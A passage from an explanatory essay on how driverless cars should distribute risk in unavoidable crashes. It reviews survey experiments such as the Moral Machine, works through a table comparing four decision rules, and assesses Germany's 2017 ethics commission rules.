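Greene discussed these results in a 2016 commentary, *Our driverless dilemma*. He pointed out that people will criticise a manufacturer whatever it chooses, either for making cars that would kill their own passengers to save a greater number of people, or for treating everyone else's life as worth less by putting passengers first. Manufacturers therefore have little reason to publicise their rules. Greene thought the main obstacle was philosophical, because we have to make our values clear and consistent before we can build them into a machine.

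The largest study of these values, Awad and colleagues' *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), used a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car should kill. It covers about 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people. Each scenario offered two outcomes, and the researchers estimated the influence of nine factors, including the number of people, their age and whether the car stayed on course or swerved. People strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Staying on course had the least influence of the nine. People were about 6 percentage points more likely to spare a group if the car could do so by staying on course, a split of roughly 53 to 47 between staying and swerving when everything else is balanced. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* notes that many moral philosophers distinguish more strongly between action and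 inaction than the participants did.

Visitors to the website had to choose one victim or the other, so anyone who thought a car should ignore age had no way to say so. Bigman and Gray, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), added an option to treat the potential victims equally. In their first study, 77.3% of participants chose it over saving the young or the old, and 61.1% did in the second. The apparent preference for saving the young therefore came partly from the lack of a third option.

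But a car can't follow an instruction to treat two people equally if it must hit one of them. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that impartiality rules out certain reasons for the choice, such as the victim's gender, but doesn't determine whom the car should hit. They asked 102 people about cases in which a car with faulty brakes must kill one of two people. Participants could save a particular person, such as a doctor rather than a homeless person, or choose an impartial rule. Depending on the case, the rule was to do nothing, choose at random or alternate between the two kinds of victim.

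People chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant inaction, 67% when it meant a random choice and 61% when it meant alternating. They were most impartial about gender (90%) and least impartial about age (41%), because most wanted to save the child. Paulo and colleagues think inaction is attractive because nobody has to deliberately decide to kill.

This doesn't contradict the weak preference for staying on course in the Moral Machine. People may use inaction as a tie-breaker once they have decided to ignore the differences between two victims, but give it little weight when they care about those differences. Every case that Paulo and colleagues tested put one life at stake on each side, so their results don't show that people would let a car kill three people to avoid swerving into one.

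Another experiment found that the car's original path made no significant difference to people's choices. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, showed people a car that had to kill either its passenger or a pedestrian. The car was heading either for the pedestrian or for a barrier that would kill the passenger. Most people spared the pedestrian. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a big effect of the car's path, but it could have missed a preference as small as the one in the Moral Machine.

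### Staying in lane when the outcome is uncertain

Participants in these studies knew who would die under each option, whereas a real car would have only estimates. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) asked 1,638 people about a car that could brake in its lane or swerve, either of which might lead to a collision with another road user. Some participants learned how likely each collision was, while others learned that the likelihoods were unknown.

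People's judgements changed with the probabilities when they knew them, and varied much less when they didn't. They seemed to regard an emergency stop in the lane as a reasonable default, even when swerving would have had a lower expected loss. In a second experiment, the car had already hit somebody, and knowing this affected people's opinion of swerving more than their opinion of staying in lane.

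That stability is useful to a manufacturer, who will have to defend the car's choice after somebody has been hurt. It could reflect omission bias or sensible caution, because a car that brakes in its lane is easier for other road users to predict, and braking makes any collision less severe.

People also consider who faces the risk. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that participants were more willing to endanger the driver as the risk to pedestrians rose, and that they would choose to save the pedestrians even when the pedestrians faced a lower risk than the driver.

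### Are these dilemmas too rare to matter?

Many engineers doubt that such cases are relevant, since a well-designed car should avoid collisions and will hardly ever have to choose between two certain deaths. Brake failures in front of two groups of pedestrians are probably rare, but cars constantly have to decide how much room to leave a cyclist when there is a lorry on the other side.

Suppose moving slightly away from the lorry lowers the passenger's risk of death by two in a billion and raises the cyclist's by one in a billion. Nobody would notice the difference on a single journey, but if driverless cars passed cyclists this way ten billion times, moving over would save 20 passengers and kill 10 cyclists. Like the licence, the policy would have statistical victims. Azim Shariff, who worked on the Moral Machine, calls this the statistical trolley problem. He told Inside Science that over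 millions or billions of such situations, "either more cyclists will die, or more passengers will die".

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describe patents that bear more directly on driving software than any survey does. In several of them, Google and later its sister company Waymo explain how a car could compare possible actions by multiplying how bad each possible event would be by its probability, then adding up the results for each action. Another Google patent describes a car that moves away from a truck on one side even though this brings it closer to a small car on the other. The patent also discusses giving vulnerable road users more space. Patents show what a company has thought about, but not what its cars do, and these don't specify how bad each event is or who decides that.

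To find out how the public would divide such risks, Krügel and Uhl showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a driverless car between two other vehicles. Participants could move it left or right in 99 small steps. Any collision would kill everyone involved, and a collision was least likely if the car drove exactly in the middle. Even so, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers. When the driverless car was empty, they moved it about two steps further for each extra passenger.

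Participants accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash in return for a lower chance of one that would kill many people. They chose much the same way when they imagined being inside the driverless car, although their choice increased their own risk. In a follow-up, 92% correctly said that the middle position was safest for the passenger, so most people understood the added risk to themselves. These results suggest that the conflict Bonnefon and colleagues found may be milder when the sacrifice is a tiny added risk instead of certain death. However, it is easier to accept a risk in an on-screen study than to buy a car that imposes it on you.

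### Four rules for one emergency

For situations like these, a programmer could tell a car to minimise expected deaths, keep to a default, give everyone the same risk or limit the risk to any one person. These rules often lead to the same choice, but an invented example shows how they can conflict.

An empty driverless car comes round a bend towards three pedestrians in its lane, with a cyclist to one side. It starts braking immediately but may not stop in time. It can stay in its lane or swerve towards the cyclist by different amounts. The table shows the chance that each person dies. Expected deaths are the sum of the four people's risks, so staying in lane gives three times 0.16, or 0.48.

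| Manoeuvre | Risk to each pedestrian | Risk to the cyclist | Expected deaths | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 16% | 0% | 0.48 | Keep to the default |
| Swerve slightly | 10% | 10% | 0.40 | Equal risk |
| Swerve further | 5% | 15% | 0.30 | Nobody above 15%, then fewest deaths |
| Swerve fully | 0% | 24% | 0.24 | Fewest expected deaths |

If the same emergency happened 1,000 times, we would expect 480 deaths under the default rule, all pedestrians. Minimising expected deaths would reduce this to 240, but all the dead would be cyclists who would have been safe if the car had stayed in its lane.

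The default rule is the simplest, and it doesn't require accurate estimates. But under this rule, the number of deaths depends on where the car was already heading. If it had been heading for the cyclist, staying on course would have led to 240 deaths instead of 480. The rule is easier to defend if the car's estimates are poor, but the cyclist's risk from a full swerve would have to be 48%, twice the estimate, for staying in lane to be equally safe overall.

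A person who objects more to causing deaths than to failing to prevent them need not choose the default. Suppose they count the death of a cyclist as twice as bad because the car swerved, much as Ritov and Baron's reluctant parents did with deaths from the vaccine. Staying in lane would then score 0.48, swerving slightly 0.50, swerving further 0.45 and swerving fully 0.48, so swerving further would be the best option.

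Under the rule of equal risk, nobody can complain of being singled out. But a manoeuvre that gave everyone a 20% risk would be just as equal and twice as deadly, so the rule must also require the car to choose the lowest equal risk. Tossing a coin between staying in lane and swerving fully would not make the risks equal, because each pedestrian would face an 8% risk and the cyclist 12%. The car would have to swerve fully 40% of the time to give each person the same risk, 9.6%. That is slightly better for everybody than the slight swerve, but many people might object to a car that chose its course by lottery.

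Limiting each person's risk prevents the car from placing a very heavy burden on one person for the sake of the rest. In 1,000 emergencies, the 15% limit would spare 90 cyclists compared with a full swerve, but 150 pedestrians would die instead. The car's choice also depends heavily on the limit. At 25%, it would swerve fully, and at 10%, only slightly. At 5%, none of the four manoeuvres would be allowed, so the car would need another rule.

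Minimising expected deaths looks fairest if the same people sometimes walk and sometimes cycle, because the rule then lowers everybody's risk over a lifetime. If some people cycle every day and others never do, the rule looks less fair and could be open to Koopman's objection to shifting danger onto one group.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

People's answers to these questions partly depend on where they imagine themselves. In the first experiment by Frank and colleagues, participants who took the passenger's place sacrificed the pedestrian 32.4% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those who took the pedestrian's place. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019) used virtual reality and animations to show people similar accidents from different viewpoints. Participants who saw an accident as a pedestrian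 preferred the car to endanger its occupants instead of them, but showed no preference for saving themselves when the alternative was to endanger other pedestrians. Viewpoint affected judgements of human drivers more than judgements of driverless cars.

To remove this kind of self-interest, the philosopher John Rawls proposed that we choose the rules of a society as if we did not know what place we would have in it. He called this the veil of ignorance. Karen Huang, Greene and Max Bazerman applied the idea to particular dilemmas in experiments published in 2019, with more than 6,000 participants in total. Some participants first considered what they would want if they did not know which of the people affected they would be, then answered an ordinary version of the same dilemma. Compared with people who had not done the exercise, they made more utilitarian choices about the footbridge, a medical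 dilemma, a real donation to charity and a policy for driverless cars.

In the case of the cyclist, suppose you are equally likely to be any of the four people, three of whom are pedestrians. Your risk of death is 12% if the car stays in its lane, 10% if it swerves slightly, 7.5% if it swerves further and 6% if it swerves fully. Each figure is the expected number of deaths divided by four, so anyone who wants the best chance of surviving will choose the rule that minimises expected deaths.

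This result depends on treating each position as equally likely. Rawls argued that people behind the veil should make the worst position as good as possible, without relying on such probabilities. His approach would favour the slight swerve in the table, because it puts nobody's risk above 10%. Rawls meant the veil for choosing a society's basic institutions, and might well have rejected this use of it. But the comparison shows that impartial people can disagree about how to weigh one person's large risk against several smaller ones.

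Huang and her colleagues' experiments show that this exercise changes people's answers, but not that the new answers are correct. A critic such as Berker could object that it treats four separate people as if they were four chances for one person. The exercise may still help with the conflict between what people approve of and what they would buy, because somebody who doesn't know whether they will be inside the car has no reason to favour its passengers.

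### The German rules

In 2017, an ethics commission advising Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for driverless cars. Two deal directly with unavoidable accidents. According to the eighth rule, genuine dilemmas depend too much on the situation for the right response to be standardised. The ninth forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age or gender. It also forbids setting one victim off against another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It adds that people who help to create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

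The public seems to agree with much of this. When Paulo and colleagues offered an impartial option, most people chose it for gender and social status, but 59% of answers about age favoured the child. A government that adopted the German rule would therefore overrule a common preference. It would have a good reason, because we usually forbid officials to discriminate by age when lives are at stake. Public opinion on age is also unsettled, since Bigman and Gray found majorities for treating young and old equally.

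The two parts of the ninth rule are compatible if we distinguish a general policy from a decision about particular victims, even though a car that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes endanger one person to protect several. Before anybody knows who will be in an accident, a policy of reducing injuries can lower the risk to everyone. Once the car has three pedestrians and a cyclist in front of it, the policy no longer benefits everyone. However, the software makes that choice by following instructions written before anybody knew who would be involved, so the distinction helps engineers less than it seems to. Participants in Chen and Xie's study were likewise more reluctant about the sacrifice when the story mentioned that engineers had programmed the robot.

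In the example, the cyclist is taking part in traffic, so the commission's rule protecting uninvolved people might not apply. If the fourth person were sitting outside a café, the rule would seem to forbid a full swerve, even though swerving would still halve the expected deaths. The rule is close to Foot's view of the duty not to injure. Participants in the study by Kallioinen and colleagues instead tended to favour minimising harm. They judged human drivers and driverless cars much alike, but this preference was stronger for driverless cars, and the researchers concluded that public opinion conflicts with existing guidelines.

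The German rules are clearest about cases where someone is certain to be hurt, and give less guidance about small risks. A later report for the European Commission addresses small risks more directly. According to Krügel and Uhl, it recommends that cars adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users, and highlights how cars continually distribute risk. Every car that drives past a café puts the people outside in some danger. No one proposes to ban that, but someone still has to decide how large the danger must be before it counts as sacrificing them.
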